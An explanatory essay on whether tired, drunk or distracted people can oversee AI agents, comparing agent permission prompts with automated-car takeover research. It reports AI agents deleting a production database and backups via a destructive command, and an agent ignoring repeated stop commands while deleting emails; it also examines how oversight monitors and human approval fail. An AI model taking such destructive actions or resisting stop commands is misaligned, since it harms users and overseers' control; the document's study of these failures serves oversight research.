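# Can a tired, drunk or distracted person still intervene in an AI agent?

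## What does it take to step in when an AI agent goes wrong?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, with little step-by-step direction. Companies that offer agents generally expect somebody to watch the work and correct it, which researchers call human oversight. People sometimes run agents late at night, after a drink or while doing something else, but most writers on oversight assume the person is awake, sober and looking at the screen. How well a tired, drunk or distracted person can still step in depends on what stepping in requires, and one well-documented accident shows those requirements fairly clearly.

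At about 10 p.m. on 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, founder of the online course community DataTalks.Club, set Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to work on moving a website to Amazon's cloud. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers and databases using a "state file" that records what already exists. Grigorev had a new laptop, and the state file was still on his old one. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, he recounts stopping the agent when he saw it creating a long list of resources that should already have existed. He told it to delete only the duplicates and fetched the state file from the old computer. The agent overwrote the current state file with that one, so Terraform's record now included the live course platform. The agent then said it would finish the clean-up with a single command, `terraform destroy`. Grigorev thought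 this looked logical and let it run. By about 11 p.m. the command had deleted the platform's database, including two and a half years of students' homework, and its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

Neither this post nor a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, mentions tiredness or drink, and a late hour doesn't prove either. Grigorev says in the interview that he was half-watching the website when it stopped loading. He is competent enough to teach Terraform, but within about an hour he made one good intervention and missed a much more important one.

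### The overseer is usually the user

The overseer is the person whose role is to notice an agent's errors and act on them. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues define oversight as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks, typically while the system runs, to reduce risk sufficiently. In a company this can be a separate job, but with everyday agents it seldom is. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent's user pursues their own goal while also authorising and checking the agent's steps. Grigorev, for example, set the task, chose the permissions, watched the screen and paid for the recovery.

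The double role matters for impairment because nobody sets private end-users' hours or asks whether they are fit to supervise. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It puts no such duty on private end-users, as the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg notes in the same seminar report.

Researchers disagree about what counts as an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes any AI system with tools that let it act. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) treat autonomy as a matter of degree that depends on how much the system completes between one moment of human involvement and the next. Their definition is more useful here because an overseer has to catch mistakes during that interval.

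### Five kinds of intervention

*Refusing* means rejecting a step before the agent takes it, in response to a permission prompt, a message asking the person to allow or reject that step. Anthropic explained in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that Claude Code by default asked before running commands or changing files. Grigorev had turned the prompts off, so a command would run unless he stopped it. Rootly wrote in its summary of the interview that he "approved" a command, but he said that he saw it and did not stop it.

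It is also becoming rarer for a person to refuse an agent's action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its individual and team plans have by default sent each action to an automated classifier since August 2026, and users are asked to approve actions manually only after the classifier has repeatedly blocked the agent. In that mode, an overseer mostly has to step in without being prompted.

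*Redirecting* an agent means changing its instructions and letting it keep working. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by cause. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or doing too much.

Taking over means doing the task in the agent's place. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 agent systems and distinguished takeover from interruption, since a person who takes over has to work directly in the task environment. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction using automated parking. A driver can pause the system and let it resume, or she can park the car herself, which takes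 more mental effort.

*Stopping* halts the agent and leaves the task where it is. Feng and colleagues note that its value depends on whether the system aborts an action in progress immediately or finishes the current step first.

*Undoing* reverses what the agent has done. Claude Code has a rewind function for this, but according to Anthropic's documentation, it restores only files that the agent changed with its own editing tools, not files changed by shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer directly. `terraform destroy` is a shell command, and what it deleted was on Amazon's machines, so rewinding would not have helped Grigorev.

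### What each intervention demands

An intervention can involve up to five steps. The overseer notices that something is wrong, understands what it is, decides what to do and acts. The action then has to take effect, which can add a delay.

| Intervention | Notice | Understand | Decide | Act | Take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | Skipped: the prompt calls for an answer | What one action would do | Allow or reject | One key | At once; nothing has run yet |
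| Redirecting | Needed | What is wrong and what would be right | Which correction to give | Write an instruction | When the agent follows it, if it does |
| Taking over | Needed, unless the agent asks for help | The state of the task and how to do it | How to continue | Do the work | As fast as the person works |
| Stopping | Needed | Only that something looks wrong | Halt or let run | One key or command | At once, after the current step, or not at all |
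| Undoing | Needed, though it can come after the harm | What changed, and which earlier state was sound | What to restore | Run a restore | Seconds to days; never if no copy survives |

Grigorev first intervened by stopping the agent, before he knew what had gone wrong. He had expected five or six new resources, and the agent reported about a hundred. That surprised him enough to stop it, and he asked for an explanation afterwards. At his second chance to intervene, nothing surprised him, and he read the proposal to run `terraform destroy` but failed at the understanding step because he did not know that the state file had changed. Human-factors researchers would call this a loss of situation awareness, where situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next.

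A person can therefore stop an agent without knowing what went wrong, but they still need to know when to stop it. OpenAI assures users that they can "easily interrupt, take over the browser, or stop tasks at any point". Passi and Singh object in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. One way around this is to decide beforehand when to step in. After the accident, Grigorev stopped letting agents execute Terraform commands and now runs every destructive action himself. He can follow this rule without working out whether a particular deletion is safe.

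Stopping an agent can also cause problems. Grigorev managed to stop the agent, but this left a half-built set of duplicates, and cleaning them up ended with the database being deleted.

Intervention can fail at the other steps too. Wang and colleagues sorted 695 publicly reported incidents, many involving chatbots and other systems with little autonomy, into 12 overlapping types of failure. In 152 incidents, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. In 60, the failure was visible but left no meaningful chance to stop it; one coding agent deleted a company's production database and backups in roughly nine seconds. In 42, a person tried to stop the system or get a human to take charge, and the attempt failed. In one case, a director of alignment at Meta sent repeated stop commands from her phone while an agent deleted emails from her inbox. She had to get to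 her computer to kill the process, and by then the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. She had noticed the problem, understood it, decided to intervene and acted, but her commands did not stop the agent, and being sober would not have changed that.

Some of the most consequential decisions come before anyone needs to step in. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study of software developers, found that their oversight begins as early as configuration and planning. Grigorev chose to put two projects into one Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, after the agent had recommended separate ones. He also chose to run the agent without permission prompts. A person can be rested when making such choices and tired when dealing with their consequences, or the other way round.

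### Fatigue, intoxication and inattention

Impairment here means a temporary loss of ability, and it comes in three forms that often occur together.

Fatigue is reduced capacity after sleep loss, long demanding work, or long passive watching. Drowsiness, the pull towards sleep, is only one form of it, so eight hours of reviewing code can wear somebody out without making them sleepy. Claude Code users have plenty of opportunity to become fatigued, since they spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic.

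Intoxication can come from alcohol or other drugs, including cannabis and prescribed sedatives. Researchers measure alcohol as blood alcohol concentration (BAC). A BAC of 0.08% means 0.08 grams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood. Other drugs act differently, so findings about alcohol do not necessarily apply to them.

Inattention includes distraction by another task, mind-wandering, and the habit of answering prompts without reading them. Developers call this habit "approval fatigue", but it belongs under inattention because even a well-rested person can fall into it.

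The following effects of inattention, fatigue and alcohol are expectations to test. Inattention should most affect noticing the problem. It should also impair understanding, because a person who has been looking elsewhere returns with an out-of-date picture of the task, and an alarm can restore their attention without updating that picture. Fatigue should also cause missed signals and make it harder to keep several facts about a long task in mind, but it should matter much less for pressing a key. Alcohol should mainly impair the decision, because a risky command may come to seem acceptable, though it probably impairs understanding too. Any of these impairments can delay sending the stop command, but none changes how long the machine takes to respond to it.

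If that is right, impairment should affect stopping least and taking over most. Undoing can sometimes wait until morning, if a sound copy exists. However, this ranking is open to serious doubt, because an overseer may fail to do even something easy. Stopping an agent means interrupting work that is probably fine, and a tired or cheerful person may not bother. Mitchell and colleagues suggest, though they did not measure it, that a tired overseer may approve quickly and accept any fluent rationale. Langer and colleagues list four conditions for effective oversight: access to the relevant information, power over the system, self-control and fitting intentions. A drunk overseer keeps all of the power, since the stop key still works, but may not use it.

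### The evidence, and its limits

No published experiment seems to have tested how well people supervise an agent when drunk or short of sleep, which would be the most direct evidence. The closest work on tiring reviewers, *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), is a modelling study. It compares a safeguard that refers five actions a day to a human with one that refers five hundred, and it assumes the reviewer's fatigue rather than measuring it. Some experiments have tested ordinary overseers. For Anthropic's auto-mode study, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use a coding agent, replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and recorded who approved it. Because the right answer is known, this design can show how often people fail. However, the testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic reports nothing about their sleep or drinking.

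Product usage data cover far more people and real work. Anthropic found that new users interrupt Claude Code in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) calculates how often users step in, the ratio of human to agent steps, and how often control returns to the agent afterwards. Researchers can't tell from usage logs alone which interventions people should have made, or whether a programmer working at 2 a.m. was exhausted or had slept until noon.

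Incident reports supply detail that logs lack. They can show that a kind of failure is possible, but not how common it is, because they contain only what somebody made public. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions about prevalence from their counts. The reports rarely mention the overseer's condition, and nobody tests for it after a deleted database as police can breath-test a driver after a crash. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) has an AI-generated summary that attributes the loss in Grigorev's accident to overreliance and insufficient safeguards. Fortune (2026) traced it to a small setup mistake on a new laptop.

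Researchers could fill part of that gap by surveying people about how often they run agents when they are tired or have been drinking. The answers would depend on people's honesty and their ability to judge their own state, and researchers would learn little from them about performance.

In the two remaining sources, laboratory tests and driving simulators, researchers control the impairment itself. In laboratory tests, they give volunteers a measured dose of alcohol or keep them awake for a set number of hours, then score their reactions, attention or choices. These tests can isolate a single step, such as noticing a rare signal, but they involve no agent and usually nothing is at stake. Driving simulators test several steps together. An automated car signals an impaired person to take the wheel, and the researchers time and grade the response. Driving is an imperfect match for using an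 agent, since a driver can see the road but a user often cannot see what a command will delete. Still, simulators are the closest thing to a direct test of whether an impaired person can take back control from a machine.

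## How well do drunk, tired or distracted drivers take over from an automated car?

SAE International, an engineering association, publishes the scale that carmakers use to describe driving automation. It runs from Level 0, where a person does everything, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. A Level 2 car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time and step in when something goes wrong. In a Level 3 car, drivers may look away, for example to watch a film on the motorway, but they have to take the controls when the car signals them to. Engineers call Level 3 "conditional automation" and the signal a "takeover request".

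The car sends a takeover request when it approaches something it can't handle, such as roadworks or missing lane markings. The driver then has to stop whatever she was doing, work out what is happening on the road and switch the automation off. An agent that pauses for approval makes a roughly similar demand on its overseer, whereas an agent that runs until somebody interrupts it is more like a Level 2 car.

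Some drivers will not respond when the car asks them to take over. UN Regulation 157, the international rule for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway, requires the car to then start a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it puts on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. The car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre, unless there has been a severe technical failure. It must also keep checking that the driver is available, using signs such as blinking, head movements and use of the controls. These checks should detect a driver who has fallen asleep, but they may miss a drunk driver, who still blinks and moves her head.

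### How researchers time a takeover

Takeover time is the interval between the car's takeover request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these handovers. Researchers usually end the measurement when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10% of its travel. Some end it earlier, when the driver's hands return to the wheel, so two laboratories can report different takeover times for the same behaviour.

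*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) provides a baseline by combining 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies yielded 520 average takeover times, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. A car at 120 km/h covers about 90 metres in that time.

Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they presumably saw no reason to hurry. Near the low end, people who only had to brake for a red stop sign took 0.87 seconds. Takeover times can therefore be a good deal longer than drivers needed.

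Comparisons that varied one condition within the same study show the size of this effect most clearly. Zhang and colleagues averaged many such comparisons. The time budget in the first row is the time from the car's request until it needs the driver's help, for instance to avoid hitting an obstacle.

| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s | Statistically significant |
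| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | Statistically significant |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with nothing to do | +1.19 s | Five or fewer studies |
| Traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 s | Five or fewer studies |
| A hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s | Statistically significant |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s | Statistically significant |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | Statistically significant |
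| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | Five or fewer studies |

Having more time to take over slowed drivers about as much as holding a phone did. This makes takeover time an awkward measure of impairment, because a drunk or tired driver who responds late may be unable to go faster or may not feel any urgency. Zhang and colleagues call for more research on this distinction between ability and motivation.

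Drivers were one second faster on their second takeover than on their first. Most experiments put each volunteer through several takeovers in an afternoon, which is more practice than the owner of a reliable car would get in months, so the published averages may overstate how well everyday drivers take over.

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues also cite 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from their own vehicles. These took 1.14 seconds on average, less than half the figure from the research literature, but they were made by test drivers whose job included watching for trouble.

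### Why averages are unsafe for design

Takeover times are right-skewed, meaning that most drivers cluster at the fast end but some take much longer. This happens because nobody can respond in less than a few tenths of a second, while there is hardly any limit to how slow a person can be. The slow drivers raise the mean, which was about 12% higher than the median in 14 studies that reported both.

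Giving drivers the mean takeover time would be enough for more than half of them, but the slowest need much longer. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, older drivers who had been reading when the request came took a mean of 4.33 seconds to start steering or braking, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a right-skewed log-normal curve, about 42% would need longer than the mean, roughly 8% would need more than 7 seconds, and the slowest 1% would need more than 10. This calculation only illustrates how long the slowest drivers might take. The group was in no immediate danger, so they would probably be faster in an emergency.

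Impairment is likely to delay the slowest drivers more than the average driver. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer mean takeover times also tend to have more variation between drivers, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation. If a night without sleep adds half a second to the mean, it may add several seconds for the slowest people, and an experiment with 30 volunteers will include only one or two of them.

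### How much time a driver should get

A driver who has just touched the brake still has to finish the manoeuvre. Liang and colleagues therefore split the time budget into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The designer has to predict the takeover time for the driver and situation. The designer also adds a buffer of extra time to cover wrong predictions and let the driver steer or brake without panic.

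Liang and colleagues estimated a sensible buffer by taking ten experiments that had produced a recommended time budget and subtracting the takeover time from each recommendation. The mean buffer was 6.00 seconds and the mean takeover time was 2.65 seconds, so more than two-thirds of the recommended time came after the driver's first response. The buffer was less than 4 seconds for one experiment and nearly 12 for another, so 6 seconds is a rough guide at best.

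The recommended time budgets ran from 5 to 15 seconds. Many are probably minimums, because in eight of the eleven experiments that Liang and colleagues list, the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tried or a longer one. An experiment that compares only 4 and 7 seconds can't show whether 10 would be better. Seven seconds is a common choice in this research, but one early experiment found that drivers given 7 seconds had low situation awareness.

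A time budget can also be too long. If an alarm sounds long before anything is visible on the road, the driver may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. One team tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and chose 10 as a compromise between safety and efficiency. The right length depends on speed. Another team judged 7 seconds suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h. Liang and colleagues describe the overall pattern as an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as the budget grows past the takeover time and then get worse. They say the pattern is qualitative, and people differ over where the peak lies. In one experiment, elderly participants preferred 45 seconds to 15.

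Liang and colleagues favour adapting the warning time to the driver, since no fixed time suits everyone. A car could give more notice to a driver holding a tablet in both hands than to one whose hands are resting on the wheel. Sensors in the steering wheel and pedals already detect that difference reliably. Measures of a driver's mental state, such as heart rate from a wearable device, are less developed and prone to noise. A tired or drunk driver's impairment is mostly mental, so it is the kind the car's sensors are least able to detect.

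### What happens after the first response

Drivers put their hands back on the wheel fairly quickly in almost any condition. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready barely changed between takeover scenarios, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex. Drivers take longer to understand the traffic, and that time varies more.

In one experiment, 60 people aged 20 to 76 used a static driving simulator, and some were heavily distracted when the request to take over came. It took 3 to 4 seconds for 90% of the distracted drivers to look at the road, 6 to 7 seconds for 90% to have their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals, and 7 to 8 seconds for 90% to switch the automation off. These times look much slower than the 2.72-second baseline, partly because they are 90th-percentile figures. A driver could also complete all of these steps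 without knowing what is in the next lane.

A smaller experiment with 16 participants compared 5 seconds' notice with 50. During the first minute of manual driving, people with the longer notice controlled their speed better and had a more appropriate awareness of the situation. So did people who had not been playing an engaging tablet game beforehand. The lane-keeping results were less consistent, and at one stage people who had not been playing did worse.

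Researchers often call these later effects takeover quality, but they don't agree on how to score it. Liang and colleagues found 38 different indicators in use. Some teams count a large gap to the obstacle ahead as a sign of a good takeover, but others object that drivers often get that gap by braking violently.

A tired driver may take the wheel about as quickly as anybody else and then drive badly. *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers* (McDonald, Alambeigi and Engström, 2019) reviewed the experiments up to that time and listed time budget, repeated exposure, handheld tasks and failures without a warning as having significant effects on takeover time. Fatigue and alcohol appeared only on a longer list of factors that affected how well people controlled the car afterwards.

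### Alcohol

Researchers have run many experiments on drunk driving but very few on drunk drivers taking over from an automated car. Wiedemann, Naujoks and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of different alcohol levels on take-over performance in conditionally automated driving*, tested 36 drivers in a high-fidelity simulator of a Level 3 car. They compared a placebo with blood alcohol concentrations of 0.05%, the legal limit in much of Europe, and 0.08%, the limit in most US states.

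In *Investigating the Effects of Alcohol Consumption on Manual and Automated Driving* (Dong, Lee and colleagues, 2024), drivers did a simple unrelated task that kept their attention off the road until they were asked to take over. They faced seven different takeover events from everyday driving, such as a pedestrian crossing the road. A voice told them to take over, and the display showed a picture of hands gripping a steering wheel.

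According to the trial's registration entry, MedPath's *Highly automated driving under alcohol*, the team planned to measure how long drivers took to put their hands on the wheel, switch off the automation and begin the required manoeuvre. They would also measure how much the car swerved, how sharply it accelerated or braked and how close it came to a collision. Raters would later count driving errors on video.

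Drivers with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08% took significantly longer to take over, and several aspects of their steering and speed control were worse. At 0.05%, the averages were worse on fewer measures, and Wiedemann and colleagues call these differences merely descriptive, meaning they could easily be due to chance.

The 0.08% result is fairly convincing, because both the response and the driving that followed got worse, and a placebo group rules out the ritual of drinking as the cause. Alcohol also affected takeover time here, which qualifies the division that McDonald and colleagues' lists suggest. The 0.05% result is much weaker evidence that a small amount of alcohol is harmless, because an experiment with only 36 drivers can easily miss a modest effect. Dong and colleagues report that in manual driving, people made more steering errors at BACs as low as 0.02%.

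Drunk people on real roads are also likely to be in worse shape than these volunteers. The volunteers had to be healthy, take no other drugs and drink moderately, which the team defined as between one drink a month and 14 a week. Nobody's alcohol level went above 0.08%. Someone going home from a party at 2 a.m. may well be drunker than that and short of sleep too.

This experiment also could not show whether alcohol impairs drivers' ability to decide when the car needs their help, because the drivers always received a request to take over. If that is alcohol's main effect, the experiment missed the largest part of the problem.

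#### Is there a second experiment?

Dong and colleagues searched eight databases in September 2021 and kept 53 articles on alcohol and driving. They classified two of these as being about automated driving: the experiment by Wiedemann's team and a 2014 paper by Berthelon and Gineyt, whose title refers to "automated and controlled driving performances".

Berthelon and Gineyt's paper almost certainly has nothing to do with automated cars. Psychologists call driving tasks "automated" when a practised driver does them without thinking, such as staying in lane, and "controlled" when they need conscious effort, such as reacting to an unexpected hazard. *The influence of alcohol (0.5‰) on the control and manoeuvring level*, another simulator study, similarly contrasts "automated processes" with "conscious processes". The review's description of the experiment also fits this reading. Participants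 drove on an empty highway, followed another car and dealt with events in a town, and alcohol mainly made them wander more within their lane. A car that kept itself in lane would not have wandered more when the driver had drunk more, and the review mentions no takeover.

If so, the review contains only one experiment on drunk takeovers, rather than two that agree. A later test-track study, *The influence of alcohol and automation on drivers' visual behavior* (Tivesten, Broo and Ljung Aust, 2023), found that alcohol and automation each change where drivers look. This could affect whether a drunk driver notices a problem, but looking is only the first step in a takeover.

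Studies of manual driving provide some indirect evidence. In the experiments Dong and colleagues reviewed, reaction times generally rose with BAC, and drunk drivers braked later and then harder to compensate. In one experiment that added a second task, sober drivers recognised that they were overloaded and slowed down to give themselves more time, but drunk drivers didn't slow down. During a takeover, the car has already fixed the time available, so a driver who can't adjust to the load has even less room for error.

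### Fatigue

Experiments on fatigue disagree with one another much more than those on alcohol, but they agree that automation makes people tired quickly. *Asleep at the automated wheel* (Vogelpohl et al.) compared automated with manual driving. Some participants were short of sleep, and others were tired mainly from the drive itself. In the automated car, drivers' faces showed signs of fatigue after 15 to 35 minutes. Manual drivers showed similar signs only if they were short of sleep, and then only after about 40 minutes. Several people in the automated car closed their eyes for long periods.

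A Level 3 car can therefore cause the impairment that makes its driver bad at taking over.

Accident researchers working for Germany's insurers concluded that 12 to 15 seconds' warning was enough for most tired drivers to take over. That is longer than drivers got in nearly all the experiments above, and longer than the ten seconds after which UN Regulation 157 lets a car begin its emergency stop. A car that follows the rule may therefore already be braking by the time a tired driver is ready. Braking to a stop on a motorway is inconvenient and possibly dangerous, but much better than having no fallback. The estimate also leaves out the slowest drivers, who are likely to include the very tired.

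Another German team found no significant effect of drowsiness on takeover time among 31 drivers. A hidden person drove a real right-hand-drive car that participants believed was automated. The team made people drowsy by controlling factors such as caffeine and the atmosphere in the car, and observers rated how sleepy they looked.

Two experiments on long drives also had conflicting results. In one, about 30 people watched a film of their choice in a moving simulator. The simulated car drove itself for 10 minutes, then an hour, then another 10 minutes, and they had to take over at the end of each drive. After the hour-long drive they were drowsier, reacted more slowly and swerved more sharply to avoid the hazard. This result is stronger because people usually get faster with practice, which should have made the second takeover quicker than the first.

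In the other experiment, 64 people rode for one or two hours with their own smartphones. The length of the drive did not affect their takeovers. Drowsiness made takeovers worse under partial automation, where drivers still had to supervise the car, but not under high automation, where they could leave the driving to it.

Several differences between these studies probably account for the conflict:

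- **What the researchers measured.** The 31-driver result concerns takeover time. The hour-long film drive affected the avoidance manoeuvre as well, and a team that looked only at the first response would have missed that.
- **How people became tired.** A sleepless night, a dull hour and a warm car produce different states. An alarm can rouse somebody who is merely bored, but it can't replace lost sleep.
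- **What people did in the meantime.** A phone full of messages keeps its owner awake better than a film does, which may be why two hours with a phone did less damage than one hour with a film.
- **How much warning they got.** Drivers with plenty of time can recover before anything happens. With a short budget, the same grogginess may end in a crash.

Takeover times vary so much from person to person that an experiment with 31 drivers could miss a delay of half a second, and it is even less likely to catch a large delay that affects one driver in twenty. A study of that size could therefore find no significant effect even if there is a real one on the people most at risk. Such a result does make it unlikely that moderate drowsiness slows everybody drastically.

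Simulators may exaggerate or hide these effects. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues note in *Automation Aftereffects* that drivers in simulator studies responded later and swerved more aggressively after automated driving, and that this seemed worse after longer periods, but that nobody knew how far these findings held on real roads. They had 17 drivers pass through the same road-work zone on a test track four times, twice after manual driving and once each after a short and a long period of automation. A test track provides real motion and a real car, but drivers there know they are in an experiment, which may keep them more alert than on an evening commute.

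#### Drivers who are actually asleep

A driver who has dozed off has to wake up before taking over. The closest comparison in the table above is between people with their eyes closed and alert people with nothing to do, and closed eyes added an average of 1.19 seconds. That average rests on five or fewer studies, and the people who closed their eyes were awake, could hear everything and were waiting for the signal.

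A driver who was asleep also has to overcome sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking and can last for many minutes. She might get her hands on the wheel within a few seconds and still be too groggy to judge a gap in traffic. A longer warning helps only up to a point, because no practical warning lasts as long as the grogginess can. Under UN Regulation 157, a sleeping driver doesn't count as available to take over, which avoids the problem.

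It is also hard to learn about ordinary drowsiness from the large reviews. Zhang and colleagues thought that drowsiness and the length of the automated drive were both likely to affect takeover time, but they left them out of their analysis because the original studies often had not recorded them. Some of the spread in the 520 averages may therefore come from unrecorded drowsiness in volunteers who had slept badly or sat in a dark simulator for an hour.

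### Distraction

Distraction has by far the best evidence of the three, since most takeover experiments give the driver something else to do. Drivers are delayed most by holding something. In comparisons within the same study, a handheld device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time, while a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds.

Part of the delay with handheld phones is presumably mechanical, because drivers have to put the phone down before they can steer. The delay is therefore probably a poor measure of the driver's mental state. Mounting the phone on the dashboard could be a cheap way to reduce it, and would also let the car blank the screen when the driver needs to take over.

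Tasks that occupy only the ears or the memory had little effect on takeover time. When Zhang and colleagues allowed for other differences between studies, listening, tapping and mentally demanding tasks had no significant effect, though looking at something else still did. In one experiment reviewed by Liang and colleagues, talking on the phone slowed young drivers by less than 0.2 seconds, from 2.58 to 2.76 seconds on a nearly empty road and from 3.52 to 3.66 in dense traffic. Dense traffic slowed them by about 0.9 seconds, whether or not they were on the phone.

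A phone call can still do harm. McDonald and colleagues list hands-free tasks among the factors that affect control after the takeover. A person deep in conversation can start braking promptly and still choose the wrong lane. That choice matters most in heavy traffic, which slowed everyone.

Distraction can sometimes help. In the smartphone experiment with 64 people, drivers of the partially automated car took over better when their other activity was visually and mentally demanding, and worse when they found it especially appealing. Drivers with nothing to do may fall asleep, so a demanding activity may have helped by keeping them awake. An especially appealing one may have been hard to put down.

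### Failures that come with no warning

Nearly everything so far assumes that the car warns the driver when she needs to take over. But a car can also fail without warning, which researchers call a silent failure, and the driver then has to notice the problem herself. For example, a sensor may misread the lane markings, so that the car drifts towards the verge.

Few experiments have tested silent failures, in which the car doesn't ask the driver to take over. Of the 520 average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected, only 34 came from conditions without a takeover request. When the same study tested both conditions, drivers took over 0.58 seconds faster with a request. Across all studies, the average was shorter without a request (2.40 seconds against 2.75), because those studies mostly used Level 2 cars, whose drivers were already supposed to be watching the road.

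Even that figure probably understates the value of a warning. Drivers who never notice the drift and crash have no takeover time unless the researchers assign them one, so the average can look good even when several participants crashed. For silent failures, the share of drivers who responded in time is a more useful measure than how quickly they responded.

McDonald and colleagues list silent failures among the few factors that significantly affect takeover time. A later project, *Modeling Driver Behavior During Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures* (2021), included a simulator experiment to address a gap in research on them. In platooning, automated vehicles follow one another closely, so a driver has very little time to notice that the automation has stopped working.

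Impairment ought to matter most when the automation fails without an alarm. An alarm alerts the driver, and a loud one can also wake her, but she will notice a silent failure only if she is looking at the right thing. The smartphone experiment is weak evidence for this, since drowsiness harmed takeovers only in the cars that drivers had to supervise. There is no similar evidence for alcohol, because a voice told the 36 drivers in the simulator when to take the wheel.

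## How often do people catch an AI agent's dangerous action when asked to approve it?

An AI agent's permission prompts are frequent, and the actions they cover are nearly always harmless, so a programmer who approves every prompt unread may work for months without any harm. A car's takeover request looks similar, but it usually means the car has met something it can't handle, and a driver who ignores it may find out within seconds that this was a mistake.

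The catch rate, the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer refuses, is a more useful measure of how well people review than the approval rate. Most actions deserve approval, so the approval rate alone can't show whether a reviewer catches the dangerous ones.

### Why an agent asks so often

When Claude Code asks for approval to run a shell command in manual mode, it shows a short description and the command itself, such as `npm test`, the example in Anthropic's documentation, which runs a project's automatic tests. The user can approve the command, approve it and stop being asked about commands that begin the same way, approve it and switch to auto mode, or refuse. Three of the four answers approve the action, and two of those also reduce the number of future prompts. Refusing without a comment stops the agent until the user restarts it, while refusing with a comment lets it continue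 with the comment as guidance.

Coding agents generate many approval prompts because they work in small steps, such as changing a file, running the tests, reading the error and changing the file again. Claude Code runs most commands that only read information, such as listing a folder, without approval, but in manual mode it requires approval for most others. Choosing "Don't ask again" covers less than a user might expect because the rule matches the text of a command. Permission for `npm test` doesn't extend to `npm run build`, and when the agent joins several commands in one line, each one needs permission. Claude Code also requires approval for any command it can't fully parse, including any longer than 10,000 characters, so people have to judge the commands that are hardest to read.

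Users can write a broader rule, such as one that allows every Python command. This removes most interruptions, but a Python program can do almost anything, including delete files. Other users turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files, describes users who accepted that risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

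### One dangerous command per session

In its August 2026 experiment, Anthropic measured the catch rate directly by showing each paid tester one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic faked only the text of the prompt, so approving it did no damage.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. With this many people, chance would move that rate by only about two percentage points either way.

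Anthropic reports that testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue probably explains the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group or how it chose when the command would appear. The people who reached 50 prompts may include many who had been clicking through quickly from the start. Randomly assigning testers to see the command at, say, the fifth or the fifty-fifth prompt would separate the two explanations.

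Anthropic also ran the same commands through the automated classifier that approves or blocks actions in auto mode. The published figures are enough to work out how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier caught 89.0% of the commands on its own. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too.

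Even that small gain would be hard to get in practice. In auto mode, a command that the classifier allows runs without a prompt, so nobody would have had the chance to refuse those six.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

The catch rate could be too low because the testers had nothing of their own to lose. Someone who knows the files belong to a research company may reasonably not care what happens to them, but would be more careful with her own database.

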